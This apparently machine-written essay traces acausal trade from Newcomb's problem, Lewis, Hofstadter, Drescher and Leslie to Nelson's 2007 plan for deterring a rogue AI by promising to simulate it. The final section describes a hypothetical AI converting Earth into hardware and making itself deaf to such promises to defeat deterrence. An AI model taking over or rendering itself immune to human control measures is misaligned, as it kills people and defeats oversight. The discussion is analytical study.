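# How the idea of acausal trade arose in rationalist and effective-altruist writing

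## What acausal trade is and which ideas it rests on

Acausal trade is a proposed exchange between agents who cannot affect or contact each other. Each agent does something the other wants because it predicts that the other does the same. The idea developed on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence that opened in 2009, and spread from there into effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time its members have. It draws on a game that two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation tried out on colleagues in 1950, and on a long debate among philosophers about what makes a choice rational. *Acausal trade*, a short reference entry on the effective altruists' own site, the EA Forum, calls it "a speculative form of cooperation". That seems fair, since neither party could ever check that the other had kept its side.

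The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a simple case in his essay *acausal normalcy*. Civilization A cares about the welfare of animals, and civilization B cares about beautiful paperclips. A makes some paperclips and B gives some animals happy lives, though neither has any use for what it provides.

The two could be very far apart. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light leaving a galaxy today will never reach us if the galaxy is beyond a certain distance. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in an image such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond that distance (we see them only by light they gave off long ago). If A and B are that far apart, no message that either sends now will ever reach the other. B will never see the paperclips, and A makes them only because it has reasoned that a civilization like B probably exists, that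 B is reasoning about civilizations like A, and that B's kindness to animals goes together with A's willingness to make paperclips.

### The exchange as a prisoner's dilemma

To see why this is hard, suppose each civilization has one spare batch of resources. A has already dealt with the worst of its animals' troubles, so spending its batch on them is worth 1 to A. Spending it on paperclips is worth 2 to B and nothing to A. Likewise, B can use its batch to produce 1 for itself or 2 for A. Such diminishing returns make a swap attractive. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a 2017 report by Oesterheld, gives a starker example. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where hardly any is left, and she can either gain 1 by her own standards or produce 100 for people elsewhere with other values.

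With the smaller numbers the outcomes are as follows, A's payoff first:

| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game played once in which each player does better by defecting (here, keeping) whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate (here, give) than if both defect. The usual example is two arrested robbers, each tempted to confess and incriminate the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also has a version much closer to trade. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, each would prefer the other's cap, and each must decide separately whether to hand over their own. If your own cap is worth 1 to you and the other cap 2, the payoffs are exactly those in the table. Any exchange is therefore a prisoner's dilemma unless something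 makes the parties deliver. On Earth this is usually a contract, a reputation or the prospect of further business, and A and B have none of these.

A can decide by comparing the effects of each choice. If B gives, A gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If B keeps, A gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping gets A 1 more either way, and A's choice cannot affect B's, so A keeps. B can reason the same way, so both keep and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by giving. Reasoning more carefully about the effects of their choices would not change this outcome.

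### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that challenges that last assumption, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already studied you, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. LessWrong readers know the predictor as Omega, the superintelligence from another galaxy in Yudkowsky's post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, and they often used the name in their later writing.

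Evidential decision theory is the rule that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Taking one box would be excellent news, because it would mean that the predictor very probably foresaw it:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work through the same case and print $999,000 for one box. That is a slip; their own figures give $990,000.)

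Causal decision theory is the rule that you should choose the act with the best expected effects. In Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. Let *q* be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, and nothing you do now changes *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says the cooperative or one-box choice can be "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause it.

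The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that people who take only one walk away rich. The philosopher David Lewis named his paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* after this taunt, but he still defended taking both. He argued that the million is either already there for you or it isn't, so you never had a choice between taking it and leaving it. On this view, the predictor simply rewards irrational people. Causal decision theorists can even grant that it would be wise to turn yourself into a one-boxer before the prediction is made, while insisting that taking one box is still a mistake when you have to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares find the charge of rewarding irrationality unconvincing, since the predictor considers only what you will decide, not how you reach the decision.

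Evidential reasoning has a problem too. Imagine that a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and a fatal cancer, and that smoking itself does no harm. Taking up smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, so an evidential reasoner abstains, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent the cancer. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and several related proposals on LessWrong were attempts to win the million in Newcomb's problem without having to give up smoking in this case.

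Philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem for 57 years without reaching a consensus, according to Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). Neal argues for taking two boxes in any version that somebody could stage with present technology, but makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that such a predictor would have to simulate your thoughts in detail, and then you could not tell whether you were the person or the simulation. If you might be the simulation, your choice might determine what goes in the box, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. The exception matters here because many stories about acausal trade have superintelligences predicting each other by simulation.

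Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, supplied the link between Newcomb's puzzle about boxes and the case of two distant civilizations. He argued that what matters in Newcomb's problem is that you get your million if and only if some process that could serve to predict you comes out a certain way, and that you have no influence on that process. The best predictive process is a replica of you facing the same choice. A fellow prisoner is usually a poor replica, but the replica need not be good. With Newcomb's sums of money, causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices once you think the prediction is right more than 50.05% of the time.

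The required probability is higher for A and B, because what each can gain is only twice what each gives up. Let *p* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A. Under evidential decision theory, giving is worth 2*p* to A and keeping is worth 3 − 2*p*, so A should give if *p* is above three quarters. Under causal decision theory, A should keep whatever the value of *p*. Lewis took the causal view and would have defected even against a perfect replica. Anyone who agrees with him will probably think acausal trade fails at this point, before any question about aliens comes up.

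### Copies and trading partners

The calculation with *p* leaves out the difference between cooperating with a copy of yourself and exchanging favours with somebody who wants different things. Later writers sometimes keep the two separate and sometimes confuse them.

If A's counterpart is a copy that runs the same reasoning on the same information, it will reach the same conclusion as A. A doesn't need to know what the copy wants or what terms would be fair. It only has to notice that the two outcomes in which they choose differently won't happen. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a universe with a double of himself in its other half. If he wanted a bird killed there, he could throw a stone in the right way here, which he called "quasi-causing" the bird's death. There is no exchange in this example, because the double throws his stone because he is a double and gets nothing from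 Leslie in return. Superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's name for choosing on the assumption that equally rational players will make the same choice as you, extends the idea from exact copies to people who merely reason alike.

Trading paperclips for happy animals is a different arrangement, because A and B do different things for different ends. A must work out that B wants paperclips before it can supply any, and must somehow decide how many paperclips a happy animal is worth. The LessWrong wiki entry describes acausal trade as going "one step beyond" cooperation between similar agents, because the parties need not be alike or share any goals.

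Oesterheld's proposal combines the two ideas, since it needs agents whose decisions correlate, as copies' decisions do, but whose values differ. If everyone whose choices tracked ours also shared our values, he points out, we would have little reason to cooperate with them beyond coordinating, because they would already be pursuing our ends. Two exact copies that both want as many paperclips as possible, anywhere, likewise have nothing to bargain over, although two copies that each want money for themselves can face a prisoner's dilemma. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a later mathematical treatment of his proposal, begins with two programs that have identical source code and moves on to agents with different goals in regions that cannot interact.

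Other writers use "acausal trade" for both cooperation with copies and trade with strangers. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, uses the example of a prisoner's dilemma against your own copy, "either in the next room or the next universe". He was distinguishing cases by whether the two will interact after they have chosen, and he kept the word "fully" for cases where they never do. But an agent can be nearly certain of what its copy will do and have no idea what a stranger will do, so a good argument for cooperating with copies needs further support before it applies to strangers.

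### What an exchange requires

Acausal trade between strangers requires each party to think that the other may exist, to be able to predict the other, and to have something to offer.

With the payoffs above, A loses 1 by giving and gains 2 if B gives. On the evidential view, A should therefore give only if its giving raises the probability that B gives by more than one half. If B's gift were worth more to A, a smaller rise would be enough. Suppose A is 60% confident that B exists. If B would always match A's choice, the rise is 0.6 and A should give. If B would match it 90% of the time, the rise is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48 and A should keep its resources.

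So A does not need to be sure that B exists. In the LessWrong entry, agents estimate how likely various partners are to exist and scale their favours to match. Critics doubt that such estimates could ever favour one action over another. *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an undated LessWrong post, uses the example of a civilization that will reward others for putting an apple in a particular spot. One reader objects in the comments that another civilization may care just as much about keeping the spot clear, and that nobody has the computing power to find out which kind is more common. Another compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager, which goes wrong by ignoring all the other gods who might hand out rewards. Critch's answer to this kind of worry is to stop looking for individual partners and produce what a great many civilizations would value, which is very hard to estimate but not impossible.

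Prediction is the most demanding condition. As another commenter notes, if B were going to look after the animals whatever A did, A could keep its resources and still get what it wanted. B's prediction therefore has to depend on what A actually does, even though A's actions have no causal effect on B. Each party acts as a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem. A can't gain by letting B commit itself and then backing out at the last moment, which is the first objection most people think of, because a partner good enough to trade with would have foreseen it. It is much less clear whether any mind could predict a stranger that well, knowing only what it can deduce about the universe in general. There is also a regress, because A is predicting a B that is predicting A. Critch thinks nested simulations are a poor way to handle this and that the parties would do better to write short proofs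 about each other.

A weak party can trade with a strong one only if it can do something the strong one finds worth the trouble. Each must also care about what happens in places it will never visit. The LessWrong entry argues that such concern is ordinary, since people care about suffering in faraway countries and even about the suffering of the long dead.

People disagree about whether "trade" is the right word. One reader of the apple post holds that the core of a trade is a quid pro quo, in which one party's act causes the other's. Another reader prefers the term "coordination".

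Three terms for where a partner might be recur in this writing. An event's light cone is the region of space and time that light from the event can reach, together with the region from which light can reach the event. Nothing outside the cone can affect the event or be affected by it. In the physicist Hugh Everett's "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world divides when a quantum process has several possible outcomes, and each resulting course of events is an Everett branch. A possible world is a way things could have gone, whether or not it exists somewhere. The choice of term affects the argument, because a civilization beyond our light cone is at least in our universe, whereas a partner in a merely possible world may not exist at all, and it is harder to say what anyone gains from its good behaviour.

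### The historical record

The evidence for how the idea developed comes from philosophy papers and books, blog posts, a few mathematical proofs, wiki entries, working papers, some long reports and many forum comments. The comments matter most for the early years, but they are the hardest to use because people wrote them quickly, in reply to each other, and seldom said where they had picked up a phrase.

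Wiki entries look settled but keep changing. A bibliography lists the LessWrong entry under its first author, as Fox (2012), *Acausal trade*, and dates it to March 2012, but the text now online at LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* includes an edit from June 2025. An early version of the EA Forum definition mentioned only agents who can predict each other's decisions accurately enough. In March 2023, an editor added the part about each agent doing what the other wants, borrowing from the LessWrong wording because it was clearer. The current wording is therefore weak evidence of what anyone meant in 2012. A "first use" of a term can only mean the earliest one found, because somebody may well have used it before in conversation, on a mailing list or in a comment that no longer exists.

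## Philosophical arguments before 2009 for cooperating with players who reason alike

Before anyone proposed acausal trade, a few writers had asked whether two people who think alike should cooperate when neither can influence the other. In 1979 David Lewis stated the problem most precisely and concluded that they should not. Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist with a column in *Scientific American*, argued in 1983 that they should. In 2006 Gary Drescher, another computer scientist, tried to derive part of ethics from the same idea.

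### Lewis's prisoners and their boxes

Lewis retold the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's sums of money. Each of two separated prisoners may take a transparent box that holds $1,000. If he leaves it he gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. Taking the thousand is therefore defecting, and leaving it is cooperating. Your own winnings are:

| | The other leaves his thousand | The other takes his thousand |
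|---|---|---|
| **You leave yours** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take yours** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The only difference from Newcomb's problem is that your million depends on what the other prisoner does instead of on a prediction. Lewis argued in steps that this difference doesn't matter. A prediction need not come before the choice, since we credit new theories with predicting things already observed. It also need not be anyone's belief, because a machine could run some suitable process and release the money automatically. The other prisoner is a rough replica of you, so he can take the predictor's place.

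The arithmetic is also the same. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, and let *p* be the probability that the other prisoner does what you do. In units of a million, leaving the thousand is worth *p* to an evidential reasoner and taking it is worth (1 − *p*) + *r*, so leaving it is better when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. This threshold is 50.05% for Newcomb's sums, where *r* is 0.001, and 75% for the two civilizations, where *r* is 0.5.

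Lewis still favoured defecting. He thought that cooperating with a like-minded partner was equivalent to taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, so nobody could consistently support one and reject the other. He also thought nobody could dismiss Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to matter, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis wrote that one-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". His own argument relies on a counterfactual: if I had left the thousand, I would have been a thousand dollars poorer. Drescher later disputed this counterfactual.

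Other philosophers questioned whether the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are really the same. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, held that only some prisoner's dilemmas are two Newcomb problems side by side. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejected the equivalence altogether. Lewis himself acknowledged in a footnote that if the prisoners are too unlike each other, every theory recommends defecting. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2005) accepts the equivalence but concludes that you should take one box only if the problem will recur indefinitely. Civilizations that will never meet play only once, so this conclusion gives them no reason to cooperate.

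### Hofstadter's superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reprinted the June 1983 column in which he introduced superrationality. He explained the idea with a division problem. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire who divides 507 by 13 can be confident that a schoolboy in California will get the same answer, although neither affects the other. If she first writes 49, then checks her work and changes it to 39, she corrects her belief about what he wrote without changing his answer.

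Hofstadter thought that people who rely on reason alone would all make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, because a valid argument must convince every rational person. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and since every player prefers the first outcome, every player should cooperate. He applied this even to a player whose opponents have already sealed their answers in envelopes on the desk in front of her, because any logic that now persuades her to defect would have persuaded them too. The argument also requires each player to believe that the others are rational, that they believe everyone else is rational, and so on without end.

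The answer to the sum is 39 whatever anyone would prefer, but Hofstadter arrives at cooperation in the game by asking which uniform outcome the players would prefer. If Lewis is right that defecting is rational, then all rational players will defect. That is consistent with the universality of reason, but it means the better outcome was never open to them. Hofstadter came close to admitting this difficulty when he wrote that it is misleading to tell the players to take their pick. To get from "we will all do the same" to "we should all cooperate", he needs a further premise, that you should judge a move by what would happen if everybody like you made it. Lewis rejected that premise, and the arithmetic lesson does not prove it.

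### A prize that only one player can claim

Superrational players do not always end up doing the same thing. Hofstadter imagined an oil trillionaire who offers a billion dollars to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send a telegram to claim the money, but the billion is paid only if exactly one telegram arrives. The players may not contact each other or share the prize afterwards. If they all reason to the same definite answer, whether to send a telegram or not, nobody gets the money.

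They can, however, all adopt the same policy of leaving the matter to chance. Let each player ask with probability *p*. The probability that exactly one asks is 20*p*(1 − *p*)^19, because any of the twenty could be the one and the other nineteen must all stay silent. This is highest when *p* is 1/20, and a twenty-sided die will do the job:

- Probability that exactly one player asks: 20 × 1/20 × (19/20)^19 = (19/20)^19 ≈ 0.377
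- Expected winnings of each player: 0.377 × $1,000,000,000 ÷ 20 ≈ $19 million

Choosing at random does not help in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs Hofstadter used, if two players both cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which is highest when they are certain to cooperate.

The prize game becomes hard when your die tells you to stay silent, as it does nineteen times out of twenty, because obeying guarantees that you win nothing. If the others obey their dice, the probability that none of them sends a telegram is again 0.377, so sending one anyway would win you about $377 million on average. Hofstadter replied that someone who would send it had never really decided to abide by the roll. If your reasoning is typical, everyone with a losing roll will ignore it too, and twenty telegrams will arrive. A causal decision theorist will answer that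 the other telegrams do not depend on yours, so the disagreement is the same one Lewis described.

A small doubt about the other players can also prevent cooperation. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, devised a game for twenty people who each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that he should refrain, but Wolf said he would push. If you think each of the other nineteen will independently refrain with probability *q*, your expected payoff from refraining is $1,000 × *q*^19, which is more than $100 only if *q* is above about 0.886.

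Hofstadter noticed that the doubt reinforces itself. If you waver slightly, you infer that the others are probably wavering too, which gives you a better reason to push the button. He called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that quick reasoners might suffer from it more than slow ones. The likeness that is supposed to make players cooperate can therefore have the opposite effect.

### The letter to twenty friends

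Hofstadter also ran a game for real money, which *Scientific American* put up. He wrote to twenty friends by Special Delivery and asked each to telephone him that day with one letter, C for cooperate or D for defect. That letter would be the person's move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors $1 each, but when a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would get $95. Hofstadter told his friends to consult nobody, and to try to make as much money as possible rather than to beat the others. He added that they were all about equally bright.

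He expected most of them to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15.

The friends' reasons also disappointed Hofstadter. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown the advantages of cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once. The writer Martin Gardner said the problem was like Newcomb's paradox and defected with a sigh. Among those who cooperated, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, Charles Brenner did not want to go on record as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Hofstadter complained that such cooperators had given the right answer for the wrong reasons.

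Scott Buresh came closer to the reasoning Hofstadter wanted. He assumed that he was typical, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He then worked out that defecting against such a group would pay about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. Hofstadter thought Buresh went wrong at the last step, when he treated his decision as independent of the others' after using his own mind to predict them.

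The choices of Hofstadter's twenty friends bear on whether anyone should rely on the argument for cooperating among actual people, although the sample is small and peculiar and cannot show whether the argument is valid. With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner should cooperate only if she thinks each of the others will match her move with a probability above 5/7, or about 71%. Two randomly chosen friends would have made the same move 56% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how far her own conclusion is evidence about theirs, but to cooperate she would have to believe that her reasoning was much closer to theirs than the results suggest. Hofstadter later wished he had included a paragraph stressing that all the players were rational.

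Later sceptics held the result against him. *Superrationality*, a May 2006 message to the extropy-chat mailing list, cites the friends' lack of support and adds that, twenty years later, no experts were using the idea to explain games or economic problems. It argues that people would know by now if the logic were sound. This is a reason to doubt the logic but doesn't refute it. Within a few months, a reviewer was discussing a new book that tried to give the logic a firmer basis.

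### Drescher's subjunctive reciprocity

Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) also discusses the prisoner's dilemma, which its publisher describes as "arguably reducible" to Newcomb's problem. Lewis held that view too, but unlike Lewis, Drescher concluded that both prisoners should cooperate.

Drescher's argument starts from free will. He held that choosing is a mechanical process and is therefore compatible with determinism, the view that the state of the world at one moment fixes everything that happens afterwards. People often infer from determinism that nobody really chooses anything, but on Drescher's account a machine can work out what would be the case if it took each of several actions and then take the one whose outcome it prefers. Clark's 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, quotes his comparison with a motor, which really exerts force even if the laws of physics determined long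 ago that it would.

Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* gives the example of a computer-simulated agent with fruit on one side of it and a cliff on the other. The program guarantees that the agent will go for the fruit by having it consider what would happen if it went the other way.

Drescher then extended this to things an action cannot cause. Call a past state of the universe a "P-state" if, by the laws of physics, it leads to your right hand being up a billion years later. If you want the universe to have been in a P-state a billion years ago, you need only raise your right hand now. Doing so doesn't change the past, but in a deterministic universe you can't change what your hand will do either, and nobody thinks that is a reason not to raise it. Drescher concluded that you have as much choice about the P-state as about your hand.

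Drescher treated Newcomb's problem as a more lucrative version of the same case. The predictor runs a simulation from a detailed snapshot of you. If you take only the large box, the snapshot was one that leads to that choice, so the million is there. Drescher advised leaving the thousand even when both boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor fills the large box only if the simulation shows that you would take it alone after seeing the million. He conceded that this advice was "shockingly counter-intuitive", but pointed out that people who would take both boxes never get to see the million.

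The prisoner's dilemma involves no such predictor. In Drescher's version, two cooperators get $99 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $100 while the cooperator gets nothing. He assumed that both players can find the correct solution and that each knows this about the other. If cooperating is the correct solution, the other player will cooperate too. Each player can therefore cooperate for the sake of the other's cooperation, which their own choice entails but does not cause. Drescher called this "subjunctive reciprocity", after the grammatical mood of "what would be the case if", and also "acausal self-interest".

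Drescher then extended the argument to ethics. The person you help need not be the one who helps you, because your decision whether to help a stranger may mirror the decision of somebody else who could help you. You may even know already that they have helped. This resembles the Golden Rule, or Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Kant's imperative does not depend on what the agent wants, whereas Drescher's agents cooperate to achieve their own goals. His version is therefore easier to fit into a purely physical world, as Clark observes, but it is narrower. It gives you no reason to help anyone unless agents who reason as you do can benefit you.

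In the 2009 talk, Drescher said that he knew of no satisfactory way to extend the argument from perfectly rational players to people like us. He also had no full theory of when one thing "would be" the case if another were. He described the book's approach as a modified evidentialist theory and hoped that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others were converging on something more rigorous.

### Whether the link is more than a correlation

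Early readers had trouble with the subjunctive relation that Drescher's argument depends on, which is meant to be something between a cause and a correlation. *Good and Real* (2009), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, agrees with Drescher's conclusions about taking one box and about cooperating, but not with his reasons. The reviewer found that the relation behaves much like a cause, and saw no reason to treat it as more than a correlation unless it is a cause. Readers on LessWrong reported the same trouble.

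Either answer is awkward for Drescher. If the relation is causal, taking one box causes money to be put in it several minutes earlier. The reviewer was willing to accept this, and suggested that people make their choices before they notice that they have become irrevocable. If the relation is only a correlation, Drescher's theory seems to recommend giving up cigarettes in the smoking lesion case, as evidential decision theory does, even though doing so brings no benefit.

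Leslie (1991) had published the best reply fifteen years before Drescher's book came out. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, he argued that his "quasi-causation" is more than a correlation but isn't causation. It is more than a correlation because it holds only between pieces of behaviour that come from similar workings in each agent. It isn't causation because the double's own arm throws the stone at the far bird, and because each double quasi-causes what the other does, whereas true causation runs one way. If a gene inclines people to smoke and also makes them ill, your smoking can quasi-cause your identical twin to smoke, but not to have the gene or fall ill. So the gene gives you no reason to give up cigarettes, but you do have a reason to cooperate with your near copy.

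Leslie also attacked the argument that defecting is better whatever the other player does. Suppose the other player is an actor who tries to copy you and occasionally slips, so that your choice does cause his. The table of payoffs still shows defecting as better in both columns, but it would be foolish to defect if you expect him to copy you. For Leslie, the table is a safe guide only if the two choices are independent, and he rejected Lewis's view that causal independence is enough.

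Leslie's distinction answers the reviewer. It applies to the two prisoners, and to Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by simulation, but not to the raised hand. In that example Drescher links an action to the past conditions that produced it, and Leslie expressly ruled out quasi-causing the conditions behind one's own behaviour. Drescher could reply that the P-state is an exception because he defined it by what it leads to, which makes the link logical rather than statistical.

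These arguments don't refute Lewis's position, since he would have defected even against a perfect replica. Arguments like Drescher's and Leslie's show that cooperation follows if you judge an act by everything that would go with it in agents who reason as you do. Someone who judges acts only by their effects can reject that premise, accept every later step, and still defect.

Leslie also discussed ordinary, imperfect people, the case Drescher left open. He argued that quasi-causation comes in degrees, and that a weak link can matter if the stakes are lopsided enough. He suggested that by getting out of bed to vote for the Democrats, he might quasi-cause ten, a hundred or a thousand others to do the same. He also noted that some of the people who share his reluctance to get up are Republicans, and that his effort would bring them to the polls too. He had no measurements of how strong these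 links are, and thought that finding out was ordinary work for psychologists.

### Players who want the same kind of thing

Apart from the Republicans, the players in these arguments seldom have rival causes. Each wants money or less time in prison for himself, and the rules of the game define what counts as cooperating. Nobody exchanges one kind of value for another, as the two civilizations do. Even in Drescher's version, where you may help one person and receive help from another, the two decisions have to be symmetrical. If one party could give a little or a lot, and the other could give something different, the advice to do whatever you would want everyone like you to do would not determine how much each should give.

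The players in these arguments also know that the others exist. Hofstadter told each recipient of his letter that there were nineteen others, and Leslie could touch his double. Distant civilizations can't be sure that the others exist. In later work on programs that read each other's source code, players could check how their opponents reason instead of assuming it. In 2017, Oesterheld applied superrationality to agents who reason alike but have different values.

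## A 2007 thought experiment: deterring a rogue AI by promising to simulate it

In 2007 Rolf Nelson posted to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and similarly drastic technologies. He proposed a way to influence an AI that nobody would have any power over. In his scenario, people in 2040 either invent a friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence that pursues human values, or accidentally unleash a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation C to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nothing you do before 2040 can make either outcome more likely. Nelson asked what you could do in 2007 to save humanity from the rogue AI.

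Nelson proposed making a loud public promise. If the friendly AI arrives, you will ask it in about 2050 to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. You will let the copy run until it thinks it is about to decide humanity's fate. If it attacks, you will shut it down before it can calculate C. If it decides not to attack and finds a harmless way to calculate C, you will let it finish. A real rogue AI will have read the whole Internet, including your promise, and will have no reliable way to tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050, so it may hold back. Nelson thought the plan had a low but nonzero chance of working.

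He added a second promise, in case a superintelligence could think of a better offer than he could. You would promise to ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise made in 2007 would have worked best, and then to act as though you had made it.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Nelson (2007) later noted, in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar approach three years earlier, with humans in place of AIs. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to tell him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this letter, and the Force will torture him unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think he is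 equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should surrender.

To support this, Elga imagined that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. When Al wakes, he doesn't know whether he is Al or the duplicate, or how the coin landed. If he learns that he is Al, his credence in heads should stay at 10%. Elga claimed that it should also stay at 10% if he instead learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. In both cases, the possibility that he is Al and the coin landed heads gets 10% and a single tails possibility gets the rest, so the two tails possibilities must be equally likely. A little more algebra shows that the two heads possibilities are also equally likely.

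Elga's second claim about the coin is the controversial one. Some critics object that it assumes the even split it is supposed to prove. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argued that Elga's principle is inadequate, partly because such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty, treating unknown odds as if they were known to be even.

Even if Elga is right about Dr. Evil, his principle doesn't cover Nelson's AI. It applies only to people who exist in the same possible world, and he called it absurd to extend it to, for example, you and a brain in a vat in another possible world. Dr. Evil knows he has a duplicate in his own world, but in Nelson's story the original and the copy never exist in the same one. If the rogue AI wins, nobody is left to build a copy, and if the friendly AI wins, there is no original. The rogue AI therefore has to estimate how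 likely humanity was to succeed, and it can't get that estimate from Elga's principle.

Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Nelson guessed that Elga would not actually surrender. He admitted that nobody could test this guess, and that neither he nor his readers would ever accept such reasoning in their own lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that, under certain assumptions, you may be living in a computer simulation, and Nelson said that nobody had changed how they lived after reading the argument. He was asking whether an AI might take the possibility more seriously than people do.

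### From a threat to an exchange

norman noman, a participant on the SL4 list, reworked the proposal with several others. A LessWrong commenter who later described their discussion thought that Nelson's version had fallen "a few steps short of making sense" but that the new one worked, at least "in cartoon form". The new version had "no first mover advantage anymore". It replaced people's threats against a rogue AI with cooperation between friendly and rogue AIs, presumably with a great many of each kind simulating one another.

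This is a smaller change than it sounds. Shutting down the copy leaves C uncalculated, but so does never running the copy. For an AI that wants somebody to calculate C in any world, Nelson's threat was therefore already an offer to trade. The friendly AI uses some computing time on C in the worlds where it wins, and the rogue AI leaves people alive in the worlds where it wins. The reworked version adds that each AI models the other, so the trade no longer depends on a human speaking first.

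Another commenter pointed out that a straightforward trade could work even if the rogue AI knew it wasn't in a simulation. The AI could spare people here if people who had won in distant branches of quantum history ran its calculation in return. It would need a credible partner and would have to regard those branches as "real enough to trade for". The commenter thought very few AIs would have such goals. Vladimir Nesov nevertheless used the proposal on LessWrong as a model of trade between possible worlds.

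### How sure the AI would have to be

Nelson tried to quantify the proposal in a draft about AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more credence to the shorter ones. Nelson imagined that Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. One of them will succeed and the other will build AIXI by mistake, but nobody can find out in time which is which, so they toss a coin for the job. Alice, who is the competent one, announces before the toss that if she wins, her friendly AI will simulate AIXI and show it whatever it would have seen if Bob had won.

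AIXI gets a reward of 1 if it takes over the world and disregards the inhabitants. It gets 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonably free, which Nelson called the "Grudgingly Friendly Outcome". If it disregards them inside Alice's simulation, it gets 0. If *s* is AIXI's credence that it is in the simulation, disregarding people has an expected reward of 1 − *s* and sparing them has one of 0.999, so AIXI spares them if *s* is above 0.001. Each extra bit in a program halves AIXI's credence in it, so the promise would still work if the program in which Alice won were almost ten bits longer than the one in which Bob won. People's chance of a tolerable future would rise from one half to nearly one.

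In 2010, LessWrong readers discussed a more general condition, which arose from an objection about who commits first. According to the objection, a rogue AI has a reason to make itself unable to understand such promises before it first looks at the outside world. When people later simulate the AI, they will find that it has already done this. The AI will in effect have committed first, even though people made their promise decades before anyone built it.

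Another commenter worked out when deafness would pay. Let P<sub>b</sub> be the AI's chance of completing its calculation if it seizes the Earth, P<sub>g</sub> its chance if it doesn't, and P<sub>n</sub> its credence that it is not in a simulation. A deaf AI always tries to seize the Earth, and fails completely if it is in a simulation:

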